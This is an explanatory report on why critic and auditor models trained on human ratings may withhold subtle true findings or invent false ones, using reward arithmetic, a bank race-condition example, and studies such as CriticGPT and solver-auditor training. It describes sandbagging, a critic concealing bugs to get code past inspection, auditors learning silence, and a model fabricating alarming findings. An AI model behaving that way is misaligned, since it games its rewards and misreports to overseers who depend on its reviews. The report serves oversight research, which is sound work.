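# Incentives for Critic Models to Withhold Findings

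## What a critic model is and the ways a finding can go missing

A critic model is a language model that reads a task and an answer to it, usually written by another model, and lists the answer's flaws. The answer might be a computer program, a summary of a news story or a legal analysis. Each claimed flaw is called a finding, whether or not the flaw is real. Companies use critics to help people judge AI output that they would struggle to judge alone, and often train a critic by paying people, known as raters, to score its lists.

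In this kind of training, a rater can knowingly give credit only for flaws the rater can confirm. If a real flaw is too subtle to confirm, reporting it may earn the critic nothing, or even a penalty, and over time training may produce a critic that leaves such flaws out or no longer searches for them. Training can also encourage the critic to invent flaws, because a rater who cannot confirm a subtle flaw often cannot refute an invented one either.

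### Why people need critics

Part of the trouble is the volume of code to review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who work with AI coding agents, which write and change code with limited supervision, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code the agents produced. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed a software company whose management aimed to double output with AI. The number of code changes per reviewer roughly doubled, automated review soon covered more changes than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

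The difficulty of checking work matters as much as its volume. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Outside programming, *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the example of a model that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and answers yes or no for each law the company may have broken. To check a single "no" unaided, a person would have to go through the records themselves. Scalable oversight is researchers' term for the general problem of supervising models accurately as their tasks outgrow what people can readily check.

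Critics are one response, and they rely on flaws being easier to verify than to find. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of bugs in code, and tests the idea on summaries into which the writers had deliberately put a flaw that was hard to detect. People reviewing these summaries alone found the intended flaw 27% of the time, while people who were also shown eight model-written critiques found it 45% of the time. The writers of the misleading summaries judged the two groups' critiques valid at similar rates, 71% for assisted reviewers and 73% for unassisted ones.

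Checking an answer is not always easier than the original task. Saunders and colleagues concede that an answer about how to solve climate change may raise economic questions that in turn depend on predictions about the climate, so checking never gets simpler than the original task. How much easier checking is also varies from flaw to flaw within a single answer, and this variation could distort a critic's training.

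### One program, two flaws

Suppose a bank's program handles withdrawals by reading the customer's balance into a variable called `tmp2`, checking that the balance covers the withdrawal, and writing back the reduced amount. The variable's name is poor because it doesn't describe what the variable holds. The serious flaw is that two requests arriving within the same few milliseconds can both read the old balance before either writes the new one. Both then pass the check, and a customer with £100 withdraws £100 twice. This might happen once in a million runs, so a rater who tries the program a few times sees no error.

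The critic's review contains one finding: `tmp2` should have a clearer name, such as `balance`.

Human reviewers have the same habit. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a typical review by a colleague as "a handful of nitpicks about variable naming". *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its method with a similar pair of critiques. One is that a function's name is not very descriptive. The other is about the real bug: the function returns a list of lists that are actually all the same list, so changing one changes them all.

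Two measures describe how good such a review is. Recall is the share of real flaws that the critic reports, and precision is the share of reported findings that are real. The withdrawal program has two flaws and the critic reported one, so its recall is one half. Its only finding was real, so its precision is one. If it had also reported a memory leak that does not exist, its precision would have dropped to one half and its recall would not have changed. Neither measure, in its basic form, accounts for severity, so a bug that gives away money counts the same as a clumsy name.

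### How raters' judgements reach the critic

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a critic called CriticGPT with much the same procedure the company used for ChatGPT, reinforcement learning from human feedback.

1. The critic writes several different critiques of the same answer.
2. Raters compare the critiques side by side. They score each one for completeness, for nitpicks and invented problems, and for overall quality.
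3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' overall rankings.
4. The critic writes many more critiques, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the critic so that high-scoring critiques become more likely.

No person has to read the critiques in the last step. The critic's reward there is a reward model's prediction of what a human rater would have thought. For most purposes, the reward model is therefore another rater, with whatever blind spots it learned from the human ones. If people gave no credit for timing bugs they could not reproduce, the reward model probably won't either. McAleese and colleagues planted known bugs in most of their training answers, partly because raters may struggle to confirm obscure claims and may not notice important problems that a critique misses.

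Such a procedure can be said to give the critic an "incentive" to please raters. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the word operationally, to mean that the training signal makes a behaviour more probable. A model can have an incentive in this sense without reasoning about reward at all, so the word can mislead if it suggests someone who wants the reward and plans how to get it.

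The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states a rule of this kind for a training algorithm that scores each output against other outputs for the same task. In each batch of training, a behaviour gains weight by

$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta \cdot \pi \cdot \bar{A}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of outputs that show the behaviour, $\bar{A}$ is how far their reward stands above the average for the task (on a normalised scale), and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training recipe. Suppose 80% of the critiques of the withdrawal program mention only the variable's name and score 0.1 above average, while the 20% that raise the timing bug score 0.4 below it, because raters could not make the bug happen. The products are +0.08 and −0.08. Batch after batch, the first kind of critique becomes more common and the second rarer, with no thought of raters anywhere in the process. The rule has another consequence.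 If no critique in the sample mentions the timing bug, $\pi$ is zero, and that behaviour gets no direct push however well it would have scored.

Models may still think about reward. The forum post *Physics of RL* points out that a model could in principle learn a look-up table of good actions without any concept of reward, but adds that explicit reasoning about reward has emerged in real training. Researchers have begun to study quantitatively which traits spread and under what pressure, for instance in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). The operational sense is enough for a critic's omissions, and it also covers invented findings. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) rewarded a model for how concerning its reports on other models were, and it learned to fabricate alarming findings.

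### Five reasons for the same silence

The simplest explanation for a critique that omits the timing bug is that the critic could not find it. The critic may lack the skill, or it may lack the evidence, for example because the code that lets two requests run at once is in a file it never received. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) reports that access to the whole codebase, with the ability to run it, helped OpenAI's automatic code reviewer catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms. Withholding here means leaving out a true finding that the critic had, or would have had if it had looked, so missing a bug for lack of skill or evidence does not count.

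The last part of that definition covers a critic that did not look for the bug. It had the skill and the files, but it commented on the name and stopped before working through what happens when two requests overlap. Looking takes computation. Trębacz and colleagues varied how much computation their reviewer could use and measured how many already known problems it found. As they reduced the amount, performance fell faster on code written by a model than on code written by people. Stopping early counts as withholding even though the critic never made the finding. The line between withholding and inability is not sharp, because a critic with unlimited time might happen upon almost any bug. A workable test is whether the same critic would have found the bug with the tools and computing time it already had.

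A critic may also detect a flaw that it cannot describe. Saunders and colleagues give the example that people can easily tell cats from dogs but find it hard to explain why a certain photograph of a cat is not a photograph of a dog. Similarly, a model might correctly rate the withdrawal program as probably faulty while none of its written critiques ever mentions timing. The discriminator–critique gap is the difference between a model's ability to detect flaws and its ability to describe them. If the critic really cannot name the flaw, it is not withholding, because it has no such finding to leave out. But it might still have been able to write that something about the balance update looked unsafe, for reasons it could not give. Leaving out that vaguer but true finding does count as withholding.

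The critic may also notice a bug in its working but judge it not worth reporting. Designers sometimes want this. Trębacz and colleagues accepted modestly lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms, on the grounds that developers ignore a noisy reviewer. They also note that a typo in a comment may not be worth raising in a personal research notebook. This report counts such omissions as withholding too, without implying blame. A critic that has learned which findings raters tend to accept could omit both the typo and the double withdrawal out of the same habit, though only the first omission is good judgement.

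Finally, the critic may have hidden the bug on purpose, to serve some end other than a useful or well-rated critique, such as getting code past inspection. This is sandbagging, which *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) defines as strategic underperformance during evaluation and distinguishes from ordinary failure. It is the only kind of withholding described here that requires anything like intent. Such withholding is plausible as a matter of design because the critic and the author can be the same model in two roles, as they are in OpenAI's code generator and code reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues say they watch for signs that the model learns to game or avoid its own checks. By December 2025 they had seen none, and the reviewer remained about as effective on the model's code as on people's, though they call their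 measurements proxies.

### What the rater can and cannot tell apart

In all five cases the rater reads the same line about `tmp2`, and the reward model gives the text the same score. Training therefore reinforces whatever produced that line to the same degree, whether it was ignorance, an early stop or concealment. A record of how the critic reached its critique might distinguish some of the cases, but the raters in the procedure above judge the finished critique.

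The rater also can't easily tell when a finding is missing. A rater can estimate precision by checking each finding on the list, but estimating recall requires a count of flaws that includes the ones nobody listed. McAleese and colleagues asked their raters whether a critique had omitted any clear and severe issue, but raters can answer that only for issues they know about. That is one reason the planted bugs were useful. Without planted bugs, the problem is worst when the list is empty. If the programmer had named the variable well, the critic would have returned a clean verdict, meaning a report that it found no flaw, and the rater would have seen the same verdict that a sound program should get. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

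To find out why a critic left out a finding, researchers use elicitation, meaning any method of getting a model to show knowledge or skill that its ordinary output does not. They may change the prompt, intervene in the model's internal workings or train it a little further. If the timing bug then appears in the critique, that is evidence that the model was not simply unable to find it, but weaker evidence that the model was concealing it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), further training restored the full performance of models that researchers had built to underperform, but it sometimes also raised the scores of models that were not deliberately underperforming.

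## How human ratings decide which findings are worth reporting

A critic that has found the double withdrawal in the bank's program can report it or leave it out. Whether training favours reporting it depends on how likely the rater is to accept the finding and how much reward follows acceptance or refusal. Depending on the rater, training can favour withholding real findings or inventing false ones.

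### The reporting threshold

Let $p$ be the probability that a finding is true. Raters confirm true findings at a rate $k_1$ and false ones at a rate $k_0$, so the chance that a rater confirms this finding is

$$q = p\,k_1 + (1-p)\,k_0$$

Suppose a confirmed finding earns the critic $b$, an unconfirmed one costs it $c$, and silence pays nothing. The expected reward for reporting is then

$$qb - (1-q)c = q(b+c) - c$$

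which is positive only when $q > c/(b+c)$. That fraction is the reporting threshold. If the reward and the penalty are equal, it is one half. If the penalty is three times the reward, it is three quarters. With no penalty it is zero, and any finding that a rater might conceivably accept is worth a try.

The critic doesn't have to know $p$ or calculate anything. Suppose 90% of its findings of some kind are true, and raters confirm 37% of all its findings of that kind. Then $p$ is 90%, and training makes that kind of finding more or less common according to its average reward.

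In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain apply the same calculation to a model that suggests edits while a programmer types. In their simplified version, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, -0.25 for a rejected one and zero for showing nothing, so the expected reward for a suggestion is positive only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The model they trained with a more elaborate reward made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate was 28% higher. Acceptance is close to the real goal for this model, because it is guessing what the programmer wants to do next, but a critic's finding can be correct even if the rater rejects it.

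Agarwal and colleagues published a form of this rule for a judge who makes mistakes, as equation 14 of their paper, within a larger game between a model that solves tasks and an auditor that checks it. Their auditor chooses whether to send a whole answer for review, not which flaws to list, but the structure is the same. In the notation used here, the auditor's expected gain from an audit is

$$I_2 = qb - (1-q)c - s_{\text{audit}}$$

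where $s_{\text{audit}}$ is a charge for each audit. The charge raises the threshold to $(c + s_{\text{audit}})/(b+c)$. With $b = c = 1$ and a charge of 0.1, the auditor needs a 55% chance of confirmation instead of 50%.

### An obvious flaw and a subtle one

The withdrawal program has two flaws, the poor name `tmp2` and the timing bug. If $b = c = 1$, the threshold is one half.

Suppose the critic's finding about the name has an 80% chance of being right. Raters can see the name, so they confirm 95% of true findings like this one and only 10% of false ones. The chance of confirmation is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.78. The timing finding has a 90% chance of being right, but raters who run the program a few times see nothing wrong, so they confirm only 40% of true findings like this one and 10% of false ones. Its chance of confirmation is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.37.

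| Finding | $p$ | $k_1$ | $k_0$ | $q$ | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor variable name | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.78 | +0.56 |
| Double withdrawal | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.37 | −0.26 |
| Double withdrawal, critic certain | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

The reward favours reporting the name and withholding the double withdrawal, although the critic is surer of the double withdrawal. It would still favour withholding the double withdrawal if the critic were certain of it. When $p = 1$, the chance of confirmation is $k_1$, so if $k_1$ is below $c/(b+c)$ and $k_0$ is lower still, the reward favours withholding the finding however confident the critic is.

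Rearranging the rule gives the confidence a critic needs before reporting pays:

$$p > \frac{c/(b+c) - k_0}{k_1 - k_0}$$

The minimum probability that the flaw is real is 0.47 for the variable name and 1.33 for the timing bug, which is impossible to meet because a probability can't exceed 1. A single threshold on confirmation is therefore lenient for obvious flaws but rules out subtle ones, even when they are certain to be real.

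The calculation does not include severity. This would matter less if subtle flaws were usually trivial, but there is some reason to think they aren't. McAleese and colleagues found that the bugs their contractors planted were harder for people to catch and more severe, on average, than bugs people had already caught in ordinary use. The contractors were trying to be subtle, so this is weak evidence about whether subtle natural errors tend to be severe, but it does show that a bug can easily be both subtle and severe.

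The critic's developers could lower the penalty. If $c$ falls to 0.5, the threshold drops to one third and the timing finding earns a small reward of about +0.06. But complaints about variable names would then earn a positive reward on average whenever they have more than a 27% chance of being right, so raters will see many more wrong ones.

A better solution is for the critic to make the finding easier to confirm. If it supplied a short script that sends two withdrawals at once and shows the account paying out £200, $k_1$ might rise from 0.4 to 0.7. Then $q$ would be 0.64 and the expected reward +0.28. So the same reward that discourages the critic from reporting a flaw without evidence can encourage it to report the flaw with a demonstration, if it can produce one.

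### Confirmation rates outside the example

Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied 54,713 review comments that three AI tools left on open-source Python projects. The best predictor that developers would resolve a comment was whether it included suggested replacement code. They were less likely to act on long and complex comments. A timing bug may take several paragraphs to explain, whereas a better variable name fits easily into a suggested edit.

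However, acceptance in the field measures $q$, not $k_1$. Developers may act on fewer complex comments because such comments are harder to confirm, or because more of them are wrong. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) encountered this ambiguity in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* when they studied CodeRabbit, a widely used automatic reviewer. Among comments that drew a reply, developers rejected 56.2% of those about how the code functions and 56.7% of those about how easy it is to maintain. But their reasons differed, and they dismissed 35.8% of the functional comments as invalid, compared with 25.1% of the maintenance comments. Some of the functional comments were surely false alarms, but we can't tell from the replies how many were true findings that a busy developer failed to confirm.

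Lin and colleagues suggest training a small model to predict which comments developers will reject, and holding those comments back. Their best version had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 76%. This filter would spare developers many bad comments, but it would also impose its own reporting threshold, based on predicted acceptance. It would block the timing finding even if the critic had no incentive to withhold it.

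Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, built a preference for confirmable findings into the reward on purpose. Their model, Arbiter, reads a program written for a programming contest and either passes it or rejects it. To earn full marks for a rejection, it must also supply an input that makes the program fail. The rewards were:

- 1.00 for correctly passing a sound program
- up to 1.00 for correctly rejecting a faulty program with an input that breaks it
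- at most 0.20 for correctly rejecting a faulty program without such an input

If a wrong verdict earns nothing, an Arbiter with no working counterexample scores better by passing a program unless the program is more than 83% likely to be faulty. Deng and colleagues had good reason for the rule, because when they rewarded the verdict alone, the model could score well by guessing the more common answer, and it largely stopped running tests.

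The results were better than one might expect from the arithmetic. On 1,046 faulty programs whose bugs had escaped a contest site's standard tests, the trained Arbiter rejected 83% and broke 51%, up from 67% and 31% before training. It still rejected about a third of the programs without working proof. One possible explanation is that 85% of the programs in its training set were faulty, so even an uninformed rejection was slightly better than a pass. A critic that mostly reads sound answers would not have this incentive to reject.

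### Raters who accept what they cannot check

The raters so far have mostly rejected claims they could not confirm. Suppose they instead accept 70% of hard-to-check findings, whether true or false. With $k_1 = k_0 = 0.7$, the chance of confirmation is 0.7 for every value of $p$, so each finding, even an invented one, has an expected reward of +0.40. Inventing a memory leak takes less work than finding one, so the reward favours a critic that fills its list with plausible technical claims.

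The direction of the bias depends on what raters do when they are unsure. Suppose raters correctly settle 30% of claims about timing bugs and accept some fraction of the rest without knowing whether they are true. The table shows the expected reward, again with $b = c = 1$, for a finding that is certainly true and for an invented one.

| Share of unsettled claims that raters accept | $k_1$ | $k_0$ | Reward for a true finding | Reward for an invented finding |
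|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in seven | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.20 | −0.80 |
| Half | 0.65 | 0.35 | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Four in five | 0.86 | 0.56 | +0.72 | +0.12 |

The raters in every row of the table are equally skilled, but sceptical raters train the critic to withhold true findings, and generous raters train it to invent false ones. Agarwal and colleagues assume that their judge is at least weakly informative, meaning that $k_1$ is greater than $k_0$. That assumption holds in every row, so it is not enough to prevent either problem.

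Raters in the middle row do much better, and the reason is general. If an unsettled claim earns the same as silence, only the settled claims affect the reward. When raters can settle a share $s$ of claims, the expected reward is

$$s\,[\,pb - (1-p)c\,]$$

The reward's sign depends on whether the finding is likely enough to be true, no longer on how hard it is to check. The timing finding, at $p = 0.9$, would earn +0.24 instead of −0.26. But the reward shrinks along with $s$, so the incentive to report very obscure flaws would be weak.

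The form McAleese and colleagues gave their raters let them express uncertainty on some questions. On the question of whether a critique contained a fake problem, the midpoint of the seven-point scale was "I'm unsure". The scale for overall quality, which the reward model learned to predict, ran from worst critique to best and had no such label. Raters who couldn't tell whether a claim was correct still had to rank the critique that contained it.

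Different raters probably resolved their doubts differently. McAleese and colleagues found that pairs of raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, and agreed much more when they could refer to a description of a planted bug. The same group of raters might also accept confident claims about an unfamiliar software library but reject claims about timing. The critic would then learn to invent library flaws and withhold timing flaws.

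### What the reader would want

Readers have good reasons to want some findings left out. Trębacz and colleagues published a rule in December 2025 for the comments they want from OpenAI's code reviewer. With $p$ again as the chance that the finding is true, a useful comment is one with a high value of

$$pG - V - (1-p)D$$

where $G$ is what a real finding saves, $V$ is the cost of having a person check it, and $D$ is the damage done by a false alarm.

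The rule resembles the rater's reward, but it depends on whether the finding is correct and on how much is at stake. Made-up numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose a better name for `tmp2` saves ten minutes of later confusion, takes one minute to check and wastes five if the complaint is wrong. At $p = 0.8$, reporting it saves 8 − 1 − 1, or six minutes, on average. Suppose catching the double withdrawal saves 1,000 minutes of repair work, takes 120 to check and wastes another 60 if it is a false alarm. At $p = 0.9$, reporting it saves 900 − 120 − 6, or 774 minutes, on average. The double withdrawal would be worth reporting even at a 17% chance of being real, but with the sceptical raters the critic wouldn't gain by reporting it even at 100%.

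A finding saves no time if the developer doesn't believe it. This is a fair objection to the rule as written, and it means that the chance of confirmation matters to readers too. If the developer acts on only 40% of true timing findings, the expected saving drops from 900 minutes to 360. The comment is still worth 234 minutes, far more than the one about the name.

A high threshold helps the reader when raters can tell true findings from false ones, so that $q$ is close to $p$, and when a false alarm does about as much harm as a catch does good. Many small comments are like this, and even a correct remark about style can take more time to read than it saves.

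False alarms can also cause working code to break. The AI company Imbue (2026) ran its automatic reviewer on 15 tasks where the code already passed every test. The reviewer raised issues in eight of them, six of which were requests for more tests. When another model acted on the comments, it broke the code in one task by changing more than the comment had asked for. The experiment was small, and the error came partly from the model that made the change, but the code would have kept working if the reviewer had raised no issue.

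The right threshold also depends on how the findings will be used. Trębacz and colleagues want automated checks used in training a code-writing model to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if the checks are over-sensitive. They want the opposite for a reviewer that people read, and they warn that using one verifier for both jobs risks failure in both.

Readers can sometimes set the threshold themselves. Anthropic's *Code Review* documents a tool in which several AI agents examine each proposed code change, and it explains how a team can write its own reviewing instructions. One suggested rule for less important files is to report a problem only "if near-certain and severe". Another caps minor comments at five and asks for a count of the rest. Both rules leave out findings, but the team knows this because it chose the rules. The double withdrawal, which is severe and 90% likely to be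 real, would have a good chance of passing the first rule. A threshold on $q$ becomes a bias against subtle flaws when it removes findings that the reader would have wanted, only because the rater could not check them.

### One score for the whole critique

In the calculation above, the critic receives a separate reward for each finding. McAleese and colleagues instead trained their reward model on one overall rating per critique. The reward for adding a finding is then the change it makes to the rating of the whole list, which depends on how raters combine good and bad findings.

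Suppose a critique already contains the finding about the variable name, which a rater has a 78% chance of confirming, and the critic could add the timing finding, which has a 37% chance. Assume the two chances are independent, and that an accepted critique earns +1 and a rejected one −1. A strict rater accepts the critique only if every finding is convincing, so one unconfirmed finding loses the credit for the others. Adding the timing finding therefore cuts the chance of acceptance from 78% to 29% and the expected reward from +0.56 to −0.42, a loss of almost a full point. If raters scored findings separately, adding it would reduce the expected reward by only 0.26.

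A lenient rater accepts the critique if any finding is convincing. Reporting the timing bug then raises the expected reward from +0.56 to +0.72, but adding an invented flaw instead, with only a 10% chance of confirmation, still raises it to +0.60. Lenient raters therefore encourage critics to report more findings, regardless of quality.

Actual raters fall somewhere between these extremes. McAleese and colleagues ask which is better: a critique that describes a serious bug but includes a false claim, or one that makes only two minor quibbles. They told raters to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise and that avoided nitpicks, which left much to the raters' judgement. A single score also doesn't directly indicate to the training algorithm which finding earned it.

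One advantage of rating the whole critique is that raters can mark it down for leaving out a flaw they know about, such as a planted bug, whereas per-finding scores can't record omissions. *Sphinx* (2026), a system for training models to review code changes, similarly scores each review against a checklist derived from the change, so a review that misses an item loses credit. Longer reviews tend to cover more checklist items, so *Sphinx* multiplies the reward by a penalty for length.

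Designers can also encourage critics to report more findings. After training, McAleese and colleagues generated several candidate critiques for each answer and picked the one with the highest sum of the reward model's score and a bonus for each passage it commented on. In the per-finding model, a bonus of $m$ lowers the reporting threshold to $(c-m)/(b+c)$. The threshold falls for true and false findings alike, so the bonus can reduce the number of true findings withheld while increasing the number of false ones reported, but it can't help raters tell true findings from false ones.

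### Feedback on posted findings only

Once a critic is in use, its developers can collect ratings from the people who read its findings. Anthropic's Code Review posts its findings as comments on the relevant lines of code, each with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button. In the documentation, Anthropic asks users to click thumbs-up if a finding was useful and thumbs-down if it was wrong or noisy. Anthropic counts the clicks after the team merges the change, and says it uses them to tune the reviewer.

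Developers can rate only the findings that the tool posts. If it found the double withdrawal but posted only the complaint about `tmp2`, the developer could rate only that complaint. A thumbs-up would look the same whether the program had no other flaws or a disastrous one. The ratings can therefore show that the tool reports too much, but they give no direct evidence of what it leaves out. Developers also use the same thumbs-down button for false findings and unwelcome true ones, so the ratings can penalise both equally.

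Learning theorists call this kind of feedback apple tasting. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) describes a learner that inspects a series of apples and decides whether to taste or discard each one. The learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it, so a learner that wrongly discards a good variety may keep doing so indefinitely.

If only one variety out of a great many is good, a learner that always finds out the truth can discard every apple until it hears that it has discarded a good one. It then knows the good variety after a single mistake. With apple-tasting feedback, it would never find out that it had discarded a good apple. The best-known remedy is for the learner to taste, at random, some of the apples it expects to be bad. For this example, a bound that Raman and colleagues cite from earlier work guarantees at most $2\sqrt{T}$ expected mistakes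 over $T$ apples, or 200 in 10,000.

Posting a finding corresponds to tasting an apple. If a few early thumbs-down clicks teach a reviewer to stop posting timing bugs, it gets no more clicks about them, even if developers later become better at recognising such bugs. Occasionally posting findings it would normally leave out could correct that. But a click shows only what a developer thought of the finding, whereas tasting shows whether the apple was good. Even with a click for every finding, the reviewer would learn $q$, which includes all the raters' blind spots.

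Most posted comments don't get a clear response either. Lin and colleagues collected 332,693 CodeRabbit comments, of which 31,073 (about 9%) drew a reply. Cynthia and colleagues found replies to only 1,056 of 15,652 comments that developers had left unresolved. Anyone who trains a critic on such data must decide how to count the ignored comments. Counting them as rejections lowers $k_1$ for any true finding that takes effort to check, which favours withholding. Counting them as acceptances raises $k_0$, because a false claim that nobody disputes then counts as a success.

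The estimated share of correct findings depends heavily on which human responses are counted. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that engineers marked less than 1% of findings incorrect. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that this meant an engineer "actively resolving the comment without fixing it", so a false finding that an engineer ignored would not count as incorrect. In the CodeRabbit study, which looked only at comments with replies, developers rejected 56.3% and accepted 36.4%. If rewards followed Anthropic's measure and treated every finding not marked incorrect as confirmed, $q$ would be above 0.99 and almost any comment would be worth posting. With the CodeRabbit replies and equal rewards and penalties, the average comment would lose 0.27.

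## Why a critic may stop looking for flaws

So far we have considered whether a critic that has already found the double withdrawal gains reward by reporting it. But the critic first has to look for the bug. If reporting it would lose reward on average, the critic has nothing to gain from looking, even if using computing time doesn't reduce its reward.

A critic may also stop looking for flaws because most answers have none, even if raters would confirm every real flaw it reported. Once it stops looking, it knows of no flaws and reports none, so even a perfect record of what it knew would show no concealment.

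### When an audit pays

Agarwal and colleagues study this problem as a game between two models. A solver answers a question, and an auditor decides whether to send the answer for a check. In the simplest version the check always reveals the truth, and the auditor gains by auditing only if

$$(1 - p_{\text{align}})\,r_{\text{catch}} - p_{\text{align}}\,r_{\text{fp}} - r_{\text{audit}} > 0$$

where

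- $p_{\text{align}}$ is the chance that the solver's answer is right
- $r_{\text{catch}}$ is the auditor's reward for auditing a wrong answer
- $r_{\text{fp}}$ is its penalty for auditing a right one (a false positive)
- $r_{\text{audit}}$ is the cost of any audit, whatever the result.

Suppose the auditor gains 1 for a catch and loses 0.5 for a false positive and 0.1 for each audit. The left side is then $0.9 - 1.5\,p_{\text{align}}$, which reaches zero when 60% of answers are right. An audit gains 0.15 on average if the solver is right half the time, but loses 0.30 if the solver is right 80% of the time. A better solver therefore gives an equally skilled auditor less reason to check.

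Developers could raise the reward for finding a real flaw. To keep audits worthwhile, the reward would have to exceed 11.5 when 95% of answers are right and 59.5 when 99% are. But if the check on complaints were fallible, a reward of 11.5 would make any complaint with more than a 5% chance of acceptance worth making, which would encourage the critic to invent flaws.

The game is harsher than real reviewing in that its auditor decides without reading the answer and incurs the false-positive penalty whenever the answer is right. A critic that reads first can stay silent if it finds nothing. If it found every bug and never raised a false alarm, its only penalty would be the 0.1 for looking, and looking would be worthwhile until 90% of answers were right.

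Even this ideal critic may stop too early. Suppose that out of 100 programs, 75 are sound, 20 have an obvious flaw and 5 have only a subtle one. A quick read is worth 0.1 per program, because it catches a flaw in one in five programs. Of the remaining 80 programs, only 5 (about 6%) are flawed. If the critic searched those 80 more deeply, it would gain about 0.06 per program and lose at least 0.10. It therefore does best to stop after the quick read, so it misses the subtle flaws.

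### Why the game does not settle

The solver has incentives too. Agarwal and colleagues assume that it gets some extra benefit, $\Omega$, from a wrong answer, for instance because earlier training on human ratings favoured plausible guesses over admissions of doubt. The solver does better by answering correctly only if

$$p_{\text{audit}}\,(r_A - r_M) > \Omega$$

where $p_{\text{audit}}$ is the chance of an audit, $r_A$ is the solver's reward when no audit finds fault with its answer, and $r_M$ is its lower reward, usually a penalty, when an audit exposes an error.

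Suppose the solver is careless and the auditor is idle. Many answers are wrong, so the auditor starts auditing. The solver now loses reward for being careless, and its answers improve. Once more than 60% of them are right, the auditor loses reward by auditing, so it stops. With no audits, the solver again earns more reward by being careless, and the cycle can restart.

The solver and auditor have one equilibrium. The auditor gains nothing by auditing more or less when exactly 60% of answers are right, and the solver gains nothing by changing its behavior when the audit rate is $\Omega/(r_A - r_M)$, which is 25% for $\Omega = 0.5$, $r_A = 1$ and $r_M = -1$. But the two models do not reliably return to this equilibrium after a small disturbance. The state developers would like best, with right answers and hardly any audits, is not an equilibrium.

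Harsher penalties for the solver don't fix this. If $r_M$ falls from −1 to −4, the equilibrium audit rate drops from 25% to 10%, but the share of right answers stays at 60% because it depends only on the auditor's rewards. Game theorists call this the paradox of penalties. Agarwal and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people did inspect less when punishments were higher, but would-be offenders also responded to the punishments more than the theory predicts. The equilibrium is therefore a poor forecast of how real players will behave, and Agarwal and colleagues went on to train such players.

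### Two models trained together

Agarwal and colleagues used two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small programming model, as a solver and an auditor. The solver wrote a Python program for each task or abstained. The auditor read the task and the program, then either wrote one test intended to make a faulty program fail or wrote nothing. The benchmark's own tests determined whether the program was right. In each of 80 rounds, the researchers trained the solver first and then the auditor.

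In two of the runs, the rewards stayed fixed throughout. The auditor's were as follows.

| Auditor's action | Default rewards | Binary rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a test that exposes a real bug | +1.00 | +1 |
| Writes a test that misses the bug | −0.15 | 0 |
| Writes a test that a correct program passes | 0 | +1 |
| Writes a bad test that a correct program fails | −1.00 | 0 |
| Writes something that is not a valid test | −2.00 | 0 |
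| Stays silent about a faulty program | 0 | 0 |
| Stays silent about a correct program | +0.05 | 0 |

With the default rewards, the auditor was never penalized for staying silent. A failed attempt to expose a bug carried a penalty of 0.15, and one invalid test cancelled out the reward for catching two bugs. At iteration 46, the auditor declined to flag the program in 99.7% of cases. With the binary rewards, the auditor could earn a reward only by testing and was never penalized for a test, and it stayed active.

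Agarwal and colleagues attribute the collapse to the tension in their theory, saying that the auditor had too little reason to keep inspecting as the solver improved. Their results suggest that this explanation is incomplete. They scored each pair of models on held-out tasks, giving +1 for a right program that the auditor let through, −1 for a wrong program that it let through, and a small positive score when the solver abstained. At iteration 46 the average was −0.166. Since the auditor rarely intervened, wrong programs must still have outnumbered right ones. With a reward and a penalty of 1 and no deduction for auditing, the formula implies that auditing has a positive expected reward whenever most programs are wrong.

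The formula counts every audit of a wrong program as a catch, but this auditor made a catch only if it wrote a test that worked. Its lack of skill probably gave it a reason to stay silent long before the solver became reliable. The solver may also have done better on the tasks used to train the auditor.

Training can also make a model abstain more often than its reward justifies. In another run, Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver alone, with a reward of 1 for a working program, 0.1 for abstaining and 0 for a failure. The solver would earn the most by attempting every task on which it had more than a 10% chance of success, but it ended up abstaining on 97.5% of held-out tasks. One likely reason is that the algorithm compares several attempts at the same task. On a task the model always gets wrong, only abstaining scores above average, so training reinforces abstention there, and the model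 may then also abstain on tasks it could have solved. In the same way, the auditor could have learned to stay silent on programs it could not break and then done so on programs it could.

In the adaptive run, a controller chose among eight sets of rewards after each round, favouring those that had recently led to good results. Two of the sets penalised the auditor by 0.20 or 0.35 for staying silent about a faulty program. Another raised the penalty for a false alarm to 1.7.

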